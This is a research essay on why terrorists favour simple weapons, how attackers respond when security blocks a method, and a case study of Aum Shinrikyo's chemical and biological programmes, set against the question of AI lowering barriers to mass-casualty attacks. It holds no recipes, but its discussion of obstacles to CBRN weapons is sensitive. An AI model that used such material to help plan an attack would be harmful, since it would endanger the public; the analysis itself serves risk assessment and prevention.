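Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, offer a more practical reason for sticking to guns and bombs, which is that these are by far the most versatile weapons. The same gun can be used for a kidnapping or an assassination without modification. They drew a random sample of 5,000 attacks from 1980 to 2005 and looked closely at the weapons of 50 groups. Among the attacks that combined several weapons, 79 percent involved guns and 39 percent involved explosives.

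Versatile weapons save a group work, because skills fade without practice and people have to keep training in every method the group maintains. A group that maintains only a few methods will sometimes lack the ideal weapon, but will usually have one that is good enough. Almost all the groups that used three or fewer types of weapon relied unusually heavily on guns, explosives or both. Such a group has little reason to maintain a demanding method that suits only one kind of attack.

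This explanation doesn't apply to a lone actor who expects to attack once and then die or go to prison, because that person doesn't need a versatile method or have to maintain any skills afterwards.

### Copying what worked

In *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*, a report for the US Congress, Cronin (2003) argues that terrorist groups tend to copy earlier successes and prefer weapons with a proven record. Chemical and biological weapons give them few successes to copy. In a count that Cronin cites, 96 percent of attacks with these weapons killed or injured no more than three people.

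Imitation explains the timing of attackers' choices, which ease alone cannot. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) reviews research that describes lone actors as increasingly drawn to vehicle attacks, especially in Israel. The method hadn't become any simpler, and trucks were as easy to find in 1990 as in 2015. Presumably, more attackers chose it because they had seen others use it.

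Imitators also seem to copy the scare an attack causes, which is easier to reproduce than the weapon. In figures Cronin reports, hoaxes involving chemical or biological weapons rose from 25 in 2000 to 603 in 2001, the year of the anthrax letters, while actual incidents fell from 48 to 25. The letters arrived only in the autumn, which left serious imitators little time to act before the end of 2001. But the later surges in CBRN attacks came from insurgent groups, and the records show no sign of a delayed wave of anthrax imitators.

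If imitation strongly influences which methods attackers choose, the danger would rise abruptly. Attackers might ignore a sophisticated method for years while it became steadily easier, then adopt it quickly after one widely reported success.

### Scruples and supporters

Some attackers hold back because they think a method is wrong, or because the people they claim to fight for would think so. *The Modern Terrorist Mind-set* (Hoffman, 2006) collects testimony about this. Michael Baumann, a German left-wing terrorist, called the 1977 hijacking of a Lufthansa holiday flight "madness" and objected to putting children's lives at risk. Eamon Collins, a former IRA member, recalled that the organisation worked within powerful but largely unspoken informal restrictions.

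The pattern of killing broadly fits the testimony. Fewer than 20 percent of the IRA's victims between 1969 and 1993 were Protestant civilians, and more than 60 percent of the people the Basque group ETA killed were members of the security forces.

But these limits apply to who dies and how many, not to how complicated the weapon is. In 1989 the Red Army Faction, a German group broadly similar to Baumann's, used a technically advanced bomb to kill a single target, the head of Deutsche Bank. Concern for supporters can explain why a group avoids indiscriminate weapons, but it can't explain a general preference for crude ones.

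Hoffman's 1994 paper has a related weakness. Hoffman infers from the use of guns and bombs that terrorists are reluctant to kill on a huge scale, but someone who would gladly have killed thousands and had only a gun would have left the same evidence.

The rise of religious terrorism allows a better test of whether scruples are the main thing preventing mass-destruction attacks. Hoffman argues that religious groups feel fewer restraints because they see violence as a divine duty and have no wider public to please. Tucker (2001) reports a similar view of amateurs, who have no organisation or sponsor to protect from a backlash. According to figures that Cronin cites, religious groups grew from 2 of 64 known terrorist groups in 1980 to 25 of 58 in 1995, though changes in how researchers classify groups may account for part of the increase. If scruples had been the main barrier, mass-destruction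 attacks should have become fairly common.

Attempts with unusual weapons became more frequent at times, and religious groups were behind all three surges in CBRN attacks that Binder identified. Less than a year before Aum attacked the Tokyo subway, Hoffman named religious terrorists as the most likely to use a weapon of mass destruction. Hoffman's paper also suggested that fanatical amateurs with professional or state backing would have little trouble obtaining such weapons, but little has happened in the three decades since to support that prediction. Looser moral limits seem to have made more attackers willing to try such weapons, without making them much better at it.

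### Lack of means

The last explanation is that attackers can't make or obtain anything but crude weapons. Cronin gives four reasons terrorist groups might avoid chemical and biological weapons, and ranks technical difficulty as the most important. The others are that easier weapons kill at least as many people, that groups copy past successes, and that a person ready to die in an explosion may not be ready to die slowly from disease or nerve gas.

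Lone actors face the hardest limits. Ackerman and colleagues think weapons of mass destruction are probably beyond most individuals who lack scientific knowledge or easy access to dangerous materials. Schuurman and colleagues report that earlier research attributes the simplicity of lone-actor attacks partly to one person having fewer resources and skills than a group. Lone-actor attacks killed an average of 0.62 people each, compared with about 1.60 for group attacks.

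Schuurman and colleagues also argue that most people lose the motivation to attack if they don't believe an attack is possible. Losing that belief could be one cause of the unrecorded changes of mind that Binder thinks possible. Attackers therefore act on their perceived chance of success, which may be wrong. If bad advice convinced someone that method B had a 10 percent chance when it had 2 percent, that person would abandon method A for one that would almost certainly fail.

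Semmelbeck's dissertation on what makes terrorist groups capable assumes that any active group is willing to attack, and it explains differences in the threat almost entirely by what each group is able to do. That assumption is reasonable for explaining why some groups attack more than others. But it can't explain their choice of weapons, because a group that is willing to attack may not be willing to use every weapon.

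The two-method example shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart using only past choices. Suppose the fourth attacker in the table below would lose so much support by using B successfully that the attack would do the cause more harm than good, and the fifth has only 3 units of money and effort to spend.

| Type of attacker | Choice when B has a 2% chance | Choice when B has a 10% chance |
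|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | A | B |
| Wants at least an even chance of success | A | A |
| Copies methods that have worked for others | A | A, until someone succeeds with B |
| Would lose vital support if B worked | A | A |
| Can't afford a cost above 3 | A | A, unless the aid also lowers the cost |

All five attackers choose A at first, so a database would record five identical crude attacks. After the aid arrives, one switches to B immediately, two might switch later, and two keep using A. A better chance of success makes B even less attractive to the attacker who depends on supporters.

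### Studies that compare attackers

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to study attackers who differ in their aims or resources, or whose circumstances change. The largest such comparison, *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019), covers more than 350 terrorist organisations. Koehler-Derrick and Milton predicted that groups with few recruits would avoid guns, which expose the shooter, and that groups hoping to maintain social order would need them, because bombs can't be used to police a town. They found that both goals and resources affect the choice of weapon.

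This is good evidence for rational choice. Planting a bomb generally takes more technical preparation than firing a gun, so a small group that prefers bombs is accepting extra work to protect its members.

The study has two limits as a test of step 2. Most terrorist groups can get both guns and bombs, so their choice between them reveals little about why groups avoid weapons that are hard to get. The theory also fits poorly for militias and for groups whose goals cross national borders. The second exception matters a great deal here because it includes al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, the kind of group that CBRN threat models focus on. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, likewise expect the scope of a group's aims to shape its attacks, with limited aims leading to a campaign of steady pressure on a government.

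The 50 groups Jackson and Frelinger studied vary more in their choice of weapons than a simple preference for ease would suggest. The average group used five types of weapon, but the Communist Combatant Cells, a Belgian group, used explosives in every recorded attack, and Hizballah used most of the types in the study. Hamas used far more mortars and rockets than other groups, which Jackson and Frelinger attribute to the security barrier that kept its suicide bombers out of Israel. More than 60 percent of the sampled attacks date from 2001 to 2005, and the older records leave out domestic attacks, so the comparison is less reliable for groups from the 1980s.

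The Hamas case helps distinguish satisficers, who look for a new method when the old one stops working, from maximisers, who are always looking for a better one. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) reports evidence of satisficing from a workshop on seven innovative attacks or campaigns, from the Palestinian hijackings of 1968 to the London bombings of 2005. The experts agreed that terrorists usually innovate to get round an obstacle, such as new security measures or a failed strategy, and that most innovations are gradual combinations of older ideas. The Palestinian hijackers, for instance, combined a tactic that non-political hijackers had used in Latin America with an existing strategy of taking a local conflict abroad.

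The experts also thought that large or wealthy groups innovate more easily, which supports the lack-of-means explanation, and that leaders who demand and pay for new methods matter a great deal. But the workshop covered only groups that innovated. Without a comparison with similar groups that kept their old methods, it can't show how often groups with obstacles, money or ambitious leaders produce nothing new. The experts recommended studying innovations that failed or never spread.

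Knight, Keane and Murphy (2017), in *Adversary Group Decision-Making Regarding Choice of Attack Methods*, draw on a literature review to sort these influences into three stages before an attack: strategic direction, incubation, and planning and preparation. At each stage, different factors can push a group towards a conventional or an innovative method. They note that conventional methods are easier to plan and prepare, but in their model ease is one influence among many. A group might rule out a weapon while setting its strategy, long before it considers how hard the weapon would be to make. The model is useful for understanding the decision, but a literature review can't measure which factor matters most.

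Schuurman and colleagues produced the best close study of lone actors, coding 198 variables for 55 people in Europe and North America between 1986 and 2015. Most were not very lethal, and they were generally poor at hiding their plans, often revealing their intentions or capabilities months or even years before attacking. Most also had social ties that helped them find the motivation or the means to attack.

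These findings count against the idea that lone actors choose simple methods to avoid detection. They also suggest that many had plenty of time, though they may have spent it thinking about violence rather than working on a weapon. The researchers selected most of the cases because unusually detailed information was available, so the sample may overrepresent people who talked a lot or planned for a long time.

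Availability matters to lone actors. Chatham House (2016), the London policy institute, found that lone actors in Europe preferred certain weapons that are relatively easy to get there. Schuurman and colleagues cite research showing that lone actors in the United States kill significantly more people, possibly because guns are easier to get. Both findings fit step 2, but they fit a lack of means equally well, since a European attacker with a knife may be content with it or may have failed to find a gun.

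### Do attackers prefer simple methods, or have no choice?

The case that attackers really prefer simple methods is strongest for established groups with supporters. The Provisional IRA had years of experience, and British bomb disposal officers quoted by Hoffman rated its skills very highly. When the British army found a way to block one of its methods of setting off bombs, the group spent five years developing a way around the problem. It was willing to do difficult technical work and chose to do it to make familiar weapons more reliable, so an aversion to hard work doesn't explain its reliance on bombs. The case doesn't show that the IRA could have built a more exotic weapon, because skill with explosives doesn't transfer to chemistry or biology.

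The rarity of terrorist poisonings is further evidence that preference shapes attackers' choice of weapon. Ackerman and colleagues note that individuals with personal motives, such as killing a spouse, commit the overwhelming majority of deliberate poisonings and infections each year. Some poisons are therefore within reach of people with no organisation behind them, so inability is a poor explanation for why terrorists seldom use them. Terrorists probably see little reason to use a poison that kills one person when a gun could kill several.

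It is much harder to tell whether lone actors use simple methods by preference or because they can't manage anything else. Very few are known to have sought a CBRN weapon, which could mean that the rest had no interest or that they dismissed the idea as hopeless. Simple methods are what they can manage, and for many they are probably enough, since someone who wants to kill a particular enemy or die violently in public gains little from a harder method. But there is no good evidence that those who want to kill as many people as possible would still choose a gun or a knife if something far more destructive were equally easy.

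For the few individuals and groups that have actively sought weapons capable of mass casualties, inability is a better explanation than preference. Attackers who spend years pursuing a weapon clearly want it, so their failure to use it can't be evidence that they preferred something simpler. Aum Shinrikyo had money, facilities and trained people, but Cronin regards even its results as a warning of how difficult such weapons are.

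Step 2 is therefore probably true of most attackers, as long as "easiest" includes the risk to the attackers and the work of maintaining their skills. Groups tend to follow habit and settle for methods that are good enough rather than constantly look for the best one, which suggests that most would respond slowly, if at all, to a modest improvement in a sophisticated method. Step 2 is false for the minority who want mass casualties and use crude weapons only because they can't get deadlier ones. The difficulty of sophisticated methods is the main restraint on this minority, so if AI reduced that difficulty, it would matter far more for them than for the typical attacker.

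## What attackers do when a method is closed to them

How attackers respond when a government blocks a method they already use is a better test of step 2 than their past choices. If step 2 is right, some should move to the next easiest method and others should give up.

Displacement occurs when a blocked attacker switches to another method, target, place or time. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also counts a switch to a different kind of crime, as when a burglar turns to fraud. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, which Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* describes as the spread of a measure's good effects beyond the places, people or crimes it targeted. For example, burglars who hear that some houses on an estate have new alarms may avoid the whole estate because they don't know which houses have them.

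### Why some switch and others give up

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that defensive measures are meant to make an attack more costly or less likely to succeed. Either change lowers a method's value in the formula used earlier, chance of success × effect − cost.

The crude method in that invented example had a value of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. Suppose new security cuts its chance of success to 10 percent, which lowers its value to −1. A second method has a 50 percent chance of achieving an effect worth 8. Its value is 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1 for an attacker who already knows how to use it, so that attacker switches. For an attacker who would have to learn it from scratch, the value is 0.5 × 8 − 5 = −1. That is worse than doing nothing, so that attacker gives up.

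Even an attacker who switches methods does less harm on average, because the expected effect falls from 8 to 4. A security measure can therefore be worthwhile even if displacement is complete, meaning that every blocked attacker tries something else.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that when a method is closed to them, career criminals and people who need money for drugs tend to look for alternatives, while opportunists tend to stop. Offenders also favour places, targets and tactics similar to those they know. By this reasoning, terrorist groups should switch more readily than most criminals, because they are highly motivated and the groups in Jackson and Frelinger's sample already used an average of five types of weapon.

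### Hijackers and metal detectors

Airline hijacking is an unusually good test because it was once common and security changed abruptly. Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. At first most wanted to reach Cuba, and later some demanded ransoms. In January 1973, US airlines began searching all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten more in the next three years.

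Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, estimated how many hijackings the searches had prevented. Landes measured how the number of hijackings up to 1972 had varied with the chance of capture and the likely punishment, then projected that relationship forward, assuming no searches and a chance of capture that stayed at its 1972 level. This projection gave 41 to 60 hijackings in addition to the 11 that took place. The paper's conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but its cost calculations match 60.

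The fall in American hijackings seems to have been due more to deterrence than to the end of a fad. Landes used foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. Halving them in the peak years would have been associated with 15 to 19 percent fewer American hijackings. Raising the chance of capture from 45 percent, its average, to 80 percent would have been associated with 55 to 63 percent fewer. Foreign hijackings are an imperfect measure of the fad, though, because security was changing abroad too.

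Landes counted only hijackings, so the study can't show what deterred hijackers did instead. Many probably did nothing comparable, since someone who wants a free flight to Cuba gains little from kidnapping a diplomat. Terrorists who want hostages and publicity have more alternatives to hijacking.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for those alternatives in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model let past attacks of one type affect later attacks of other types, and they used it to test whether attack numbers changed when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Incidents involving diplomats also fell, which looks like a diffusion of benefits, since airports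 didn't install the detectors to protect diplomats.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises a 2006 review that combined five studies of airport security. On average, the measures were associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that terrorists switch methods, but it doesn't prove that they replaced every hijacking. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably counted many of the same attacks. A real rise or fall can also fail to reach statistical significance. And a simple count gives hijacking a full airliner the same weight as murdering one official. This matters because, according to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that a move from attacking facilities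 to attacking people may have reduced the number of incidents while increasing the harm to people.

A later study seems to contradict the claim that metal detectors deterred terrorists from hijacking at all. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. They modelled the hazard of a new attempt, which is the rate at which the next one arrives:

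hazard = baseline hazard × exp(β × policy + other factors)

The variable "policy" is 0 before a measure begins and 1 afterwards, so the measure multiplies the hazard by exp(β). For hijackers without a terrorist motive, β for the measures of early 1973 was −0.996, which multiplies the hazard by 0.37, a fall of 63 percent. For terrorists, β was −0.644, which corresponds to a 47 percent fall, but this estimate was not statistically significant.

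Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists, which is a stronger conclusion than their data support. They estimated a 47 percent fall in terrorist hijackings from only 123 cases, and the standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 76 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers themselves call the support for it weak.

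The study was also poorly suited to detecting an effect on terrorists. Only five terrorist hijackings began in the United States, which introduced the detectors all at once. Other countries introduced them gradually, but the model uses February 1973 as the starting date everywhere, which would make any effect harder to detect. An effect estimated from that date would also include the effects of two other new measures, police officers at American checkpoints and an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers. The results are therefore compatible with Enders and Sandler's finding that detectors reduced terrorist hijackings.

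Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings became more frequent after several successes close together. They cite Holden's estimate that each successful extortion hijacking in the United States led to an average of two more attempts. If so, preventing one successful hijacking also prevents some imitations, which could partly offset displacement.

### Domestic gas and suicide in Britain

Suicide provides another test, because people who lose access to one method often have several others within reach. In the 1960s, the gas piped to British homes became much less poisonous. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides then fell markedly in every age and sex group. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, reported that the overall British suicide rate also fell between 1962 and 1971, even though unemployment was rising.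 Many people who might have died by gas evidently did not die by another method.

It is harder to say how many people did switch. Kreitman found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups, which could mean that people switched methods. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew studied Scotland and the Netherlands, where the change of gas seemed to have less effect, and concluded that suicides by other methods had risen at the same time as the gas changed but not because of it.

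Unemployment is one possible cause of that rise. Kreitman and Platt found that it correlated at 0.88 with suicides by other methods between 1955 and 1980. That fits Clarke and Mayhew's explanation, but two numbers that rise over the same years can be strongly correlated without either affecting the other. Some displacement could also have occurred alongside the effect of unemployment.

### Burglary, fraud and ideological commitment

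The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary crime. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime, such as better locks and street lighting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that 26 percent of their tests for displacement found signs of it, while 27 percent found signs of diffusion.

These are percentages of tests, so they don't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. Reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the two effects, less crime tended to move to another place than was prevented.

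Only 49 of the tests looked for a change of tactics, so the evidence most relevant here is much more limited. Eleven of the 49 (22 percent) found such a change, and six (12 percent) found that the benefits had spread to other tactics. Displacement to other tactics was therefore still uncommon, but it was nearly twice as common as diffusion of benefits.

Studies also miss some displacement, because offenders may move outside the study area or turn to crimes that victims seldom report. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review, partly addresses the first problem by covering 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas. It again found displacement uncommon.

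These findings apply poorly to ideologically committed groups. A casual thief can stop stealing without giving up anything important, but a terrorist group that stops attacking may lose its reason to exist. A suicidal crisis often passes before the person finds another method, whereas an organisation can keep the same aim for decades, assign members to study a new method and replace those who leave. The rise in other attacks after 1973 is a better guide to such groups than the burglary studies.

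It is harder to predict whether lone actors will switch methods or give up. They have fewer skills to draw on than a group, which should make them more likely to give up. But many of those Schuurman and colleagues studied had revealed their intentions months or years before attacking, so they were not acting on impulse. Lone actors plausibly switch methods less often than groups and more often than opportunistic thieves, though none of these studies tests that directly.

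### Explosives ingredients and vehicle barriers

Two recent kinds of control apply to crude attacks themselves. European Union rules restrict public sales of certain chemicals used to make explosives and require sellers to report suspicious purchases. Cities have put barriers around crowded places to stop vehicle attacks. The chemical controls make explosives harder to obtain wherever the attacker intends to use them, so they should push attackers towards other weapons. A barrier protects only one place, so the obvious response is to attack somewhere else, which takes no new skill.

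A would-be bomber who turns to a gun may be more likely to carry out an attack, since gun plots went ahead more often than bomb plots in START's American data. But bomb plots may fail partly because chemical controls and sellers' reports expose them. Where guns are hard to get, someone who can't make a bomb may also have to settle for a knife.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after a control is introduced is a weak way to evaluate it when attacks are rare. Vehicles featured in only one of the 45 attacks and plots that Europol recorded in 2025. If such cases arise independently at an average of one a year, a given year has a 37 percent chance of having none, even with no new control. A city that installs barriers and then sees no vehicle attacks for several years has therefore learned little about whether the barriers work. Researchers could test airport controls much better because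 hijackings were so frequent.

### Which way attackers move

Attackers have moved to both easier and harder methods. The table compares five cases, including several from earlier sections. Its last column gives a rough judgement of effort. The final case covers plots that people abandoned for various reasons, not because of a single control.

| What happened to the old method | What attackers did next | Source | Effort of the new method |
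|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors made hijacking harder | More kidnappings and barricade missions | Enders and Sandler | Similar |
| Embassies became harder to seize | More assassinations | Enders and Sandler | Probably less |
| A barrier kept suicide bombers out of Israel | Hamas relied more on rockets and mortars | Jackson and Frelinger | More equipment |
| The British army blocked a way of setting off bombs | The IRA spent five years getting round the problem | Hoffman | More |
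| Plotters abandoned 32 CBRN plots | At least 12 conventional plots followed | Binder | Less |

Enders gives the clearest evidence that attackers who lose one method switch to another of similar complexity. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other logistically complex attacks. Groups that could organise a hijacking already had the people and planning skills to take hostages elsewhere, and kidnapping, like hijacking, gave them someone to bargain over.

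The moves to harder methods came from organisations with time, money and a strong reason to keep attacking. Even then, the IRA went on using bombs and Hamas used weapons that other armed groups already had. This fits the finding from ordinary crime that offenders stay close to methods they know. Moves to harder methods are also easy to overcount, because historians write more often about groups that overcame an obstacle than about groups that tried and failed.

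Someone who can't obtain a CBRN weapon is in a different position from a blocked hijacker, because there may be no other method of similar difficulty that could kill as many people. A person who has already failed at something hard is unlikely to succeed at something harder. The most likely outcomes are a conventional attack or no attack, and Binder's abandoned plots include some where the plotters turned to conventional attacks.

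Switching to a conventional attack can reduce or increase expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plot has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths. If a control makes the plotter switch to a shooting with an 80 percent chance of killing five people, expected deaths fall to 4, even though a successful attack is far more likely. But if the original plot had only a one in 100,000 chance of success, the same switch raises expected deaths from 1 to 4. The value of closing off a sophisticated method therefore depends heavily on how likely the plotters were to succeed with it.

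## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that wanted sophisticated weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the hardest case for step 2. Its members had committed murders by ordinary means without being caught, and the group could afford guns and bought some. It still spent about five years trying to make and use biological and chemical weapons.

Much of what researchers know about those efforts comes from a handful of people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them then on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because it had hurt people, and apparently nobody had questioned members in detail about the biological one. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises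 its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, so the two accounts aren't independent. The former leaders were recalling events from well over a decade earlier, and Japan executed 13 members in 2018, so researchers can no longer check many of the details.

### Beliefs, recruits and first murders

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, started the yoga group that became Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and roughly 1,100 of them had left their families to live in its communes. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, many of Aum's senior figures had graduated from elite universities. They included a heart surgeon, another doctor, a lawyer and several scientists.

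Asahara began predicting an apocalypse in 1985. Aum's members at first saw their task as preventing it, later expected only to survive it, and finally believed they should bring it on. Asahara also extended *poa*, a ritual meant to help a dead person towards a better rebirth, to include killing people who threatened the group's mission, supposedly to save them from aeons in hell. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the second of the two doctors, recalled feeling elated at being chosen for a murder. Aum therefore lacked the scruples that held back some of the IRA and German militants, and it had few outside supporters to offend.

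The violence began inside the group. In autumn 1988 a member died during ascetic training, and the leaders hid the death. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped hide it, decided to leave and expose it, and members strangled him in February 1989. That November, several members broke into the home of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families who opposed Aum, and killed him, his wife and their infant son. The group hid its part in the Sakamoto murders for almost six years.

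In February 1990 Aum ran candidates for parliament, spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Bleek sees this humiliation as the trigger for the decision to start the apocalypse instead of waiting for it. The World Religions and Spirituality Project puts more weight on trouble within the group, because the beatings of members and the first death came before any serious pressure from outside. The defeat probably sped up a turn to violence that had already begun. Asahara had asked his followers to name the most potent poison while they were planning to kill Sakamoto, months before the vote.

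### What the attacks did

The table lists Aum's best-documented attacks. It leaves out other violence against dissidents and opponents, including several attempts to assassinate individuals with chemical agents.

| Date | Target | Means | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Shuji Taguchi, a member trying to leave | Strangling | 1 |
| November 1989 | Tsutsumi Sakamoto and his family | Physical assault at home | 3 |
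| Spring 1990 | Sites in and around Tokyo | Biological | None known |
| 1993 | Tokyo | Biological, several attempts | None known |
| June 1994 | Matsumoto, a city in central Japan | Sarin, a nerve agent | 8 |
| February 1995 | Kiyoshi Kariya, a member's brother | Kidnapping | 1 |
| March 1995 | Tokyo subway | Sarin | 14 |

Many sources give lower death tolls for the two sarin attacks. The Spokesman-Review reported 12 deaths in Tokyo in 1995, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project lists 13 in Tokyo and seven in Matsumoto. The current totals are higher because they include victims who died long afterwards, one of them in 2008. Estimates of injuries in Tokyo range from about 1,000 to more than 5,000, probably because the larger ones include everyone who sought medical help.

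Aum's two sarin attacks killed 22 people, far more than its murders by ordinary means in the table. But a crude mass attack might have done at least as much damage. One gunman at the Pulse nightclub killed more than twice as many people as the two sarin attacks combined, although the sarin injured far more.

### Why ordinary weapons weren't enough for Aum

Part of Aum's record fits step 2 well. Members used their hands or a rope when they wanted to silence one person, but no crude method would have been enough once their aim became the destruction of Japanese society. On this reading, Aum belongs to the minority of attackers who want mass casualties and turn to sophisticated weapons because simpler means could not achieve their aim.

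The Matsumoto attack fits less well. It was aimed at judges hearing a case that involved Aum, and killing a few judges doesn't require a nerve agent. The assassinations that members attempted with chemicals, generally without success, didn't require chemicals either. Aum had already killed chosen individuals with much less trouble, so step 2 is wrong for these attacks.

Asahara's fascination with exotic weapons explains some of this. Members were interested in plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to look for writings on earthquake machines. The group bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium there for a nuclear bomb. Members sang songs in praise of sarin after the group began making it. In the formula used earlier, the "effect" of such a weapon included its religious meaning, which a rifle lacked no matter how many people it killed.

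Rivalry among the leaders also pushed the group toward sophisticated weapons. Senior followers competed for Asahara's favour, some by proposing people to kill. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a report on the launch of the Danzig study, describes leaders exaggerating the progress of their weapons projects to please Asahara. He therefore made his choices with an inflated sense of how likely these difficult projects were to succeed.

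Secrecy made Aum's weapons work harder. The group avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material because it feared investigators could trace the orders. Many people near the top knew little about the weapons programmes, and roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out most of the serious crimes. Bleek argues that each crime made the next easier to commit and leaving harder, since everyone involved had something to hide. This kept the group together, but it also left very few people to do and assess all of the difficult work.

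The police could have stopped Aum much earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues called the policing "remarkably lax". Yet even unrelated police work disrupted the programmes. When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, Aum assumed a raid was coming, dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't revive the biological work until 1992.

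Fear of another raid led to the subway attack. On 18 March 1995 Asahara learned that the police were preparing to search Aum's buildings, and he ordered followers to make sarin. Two days later they released it on trains serving the government district, where the police had their headquarters. The World Religions and Spirituality Project considers the attack more likely an attempt to disrupt the police than the start of a cosmic war. Aum had made and used sarin before, and two days left no time to develop anything new. Sarin may therefore have been close to the simplest method available to Aum that week, though a nerve agent would be among the hardest options for most attackers.

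Aum also moved towards easier methods over time. It never got near a nuclear weapon, its biological attacks failed, and Bleek describes the chemical programme as beginning alongside the biological one and eventually replacing it. This resembles the displacement among hijackers, except that Aum was responding to its own failures instead of to new security measures. The shift was uneven. In 1993 the group went back to a biological agent that had failed three years before, and at the launch Danzig remarked how striking it was "that they kept coming back to this".

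### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. A textbook can describe an operation accurately and still leave the reader unable to perform it. A chatbot mostly supplies what can be put into words, so if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a weapon, the chatbot's advice should help an attacker only a little.

Danzig thinks a lack of hands-on skill was a large part of Aum's problem. He said at the launch that biological work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology from the one the project needed. Bleek agrees that the case shows that such skill matters, and that it matters more for biology than for chemistry.

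But Bleek also argues that Aum's failures owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and the history gives this some support. People acquire tacit knowledge by trying something, seeing what went wrong and adjusting, and Aum had years to do this. Its own tests gave no sign that its first biological product worked, and one member fell into a vat of it, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms afterwards. The group used the product anyway. It tried new things after each failure but rarely seems to have established what had gone wrong. Its lack of tacit knowledge was therefore partly a result of how the organisation worked.

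Asahara ran the chemical and biological programmes with the same money, secrecy and flattering deputies, but only the biological weapons failed. Poor organisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Something about the work itself, or the people doing it, must have made the difference.

Aum's greater success with chemical weapons could mean that biological weapons demand more tacit knowledge, or just that Aum happened to recruit a better chemist than biologist. Masami Tsuchiya, who was central to making the sarin, had trained as a chemist, so his education suited his job much better than the chief biologist's did. We can't separate the two explanations using one group with one leading specialist in each field, and no other group has come close enough to Aum's scale to provide a second comparison.

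Bleek's most important point may be that the biological failure had more causes than it needed. Had Aum overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, others were waiting. Some invented numbers make clear why this matters for advice of any kind. Suppose that a project has to get past four independent obstacles, with a 20 percent chance at each:

chance of success = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

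Advice that removes one obstacle completely raises the overall chance of success fivefold, but only to 0.8 percent. Advice that raises the chance of overcoming each obstacle to 60 percent brings the overall chance to about 13 percent. An experiment that measures how much AI helps with one task can't distinguish between these situations.

The obstacles a real group faces aren't independent, either. Deputies who hide bad results lower the chance of success at every stage, and technical advice on one stage can't make up for that.

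### Did Aum come close?

People have taken nearly opposite lessons from this history. One is that even a rich group with scientists fails at biological weapons. Asahara seems to have drawn a similar lesson after the repeated failures, when he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that the warnings were a trick but agrees that successful bioterrorism is harder than people often suggest.

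American officials mostly concluded that a group intent on mass murder had come alarmingly close to committing it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement, described Aum as "a clear danger" to Japan's government and to American security interests. At the Senate hearings, Kyle Olson, a weapons expert, accepted that Aum had made many mistakes and wasn't very competent. He found this more worrying, because if such a group could secretly make chemical and biological weapons, others could too.

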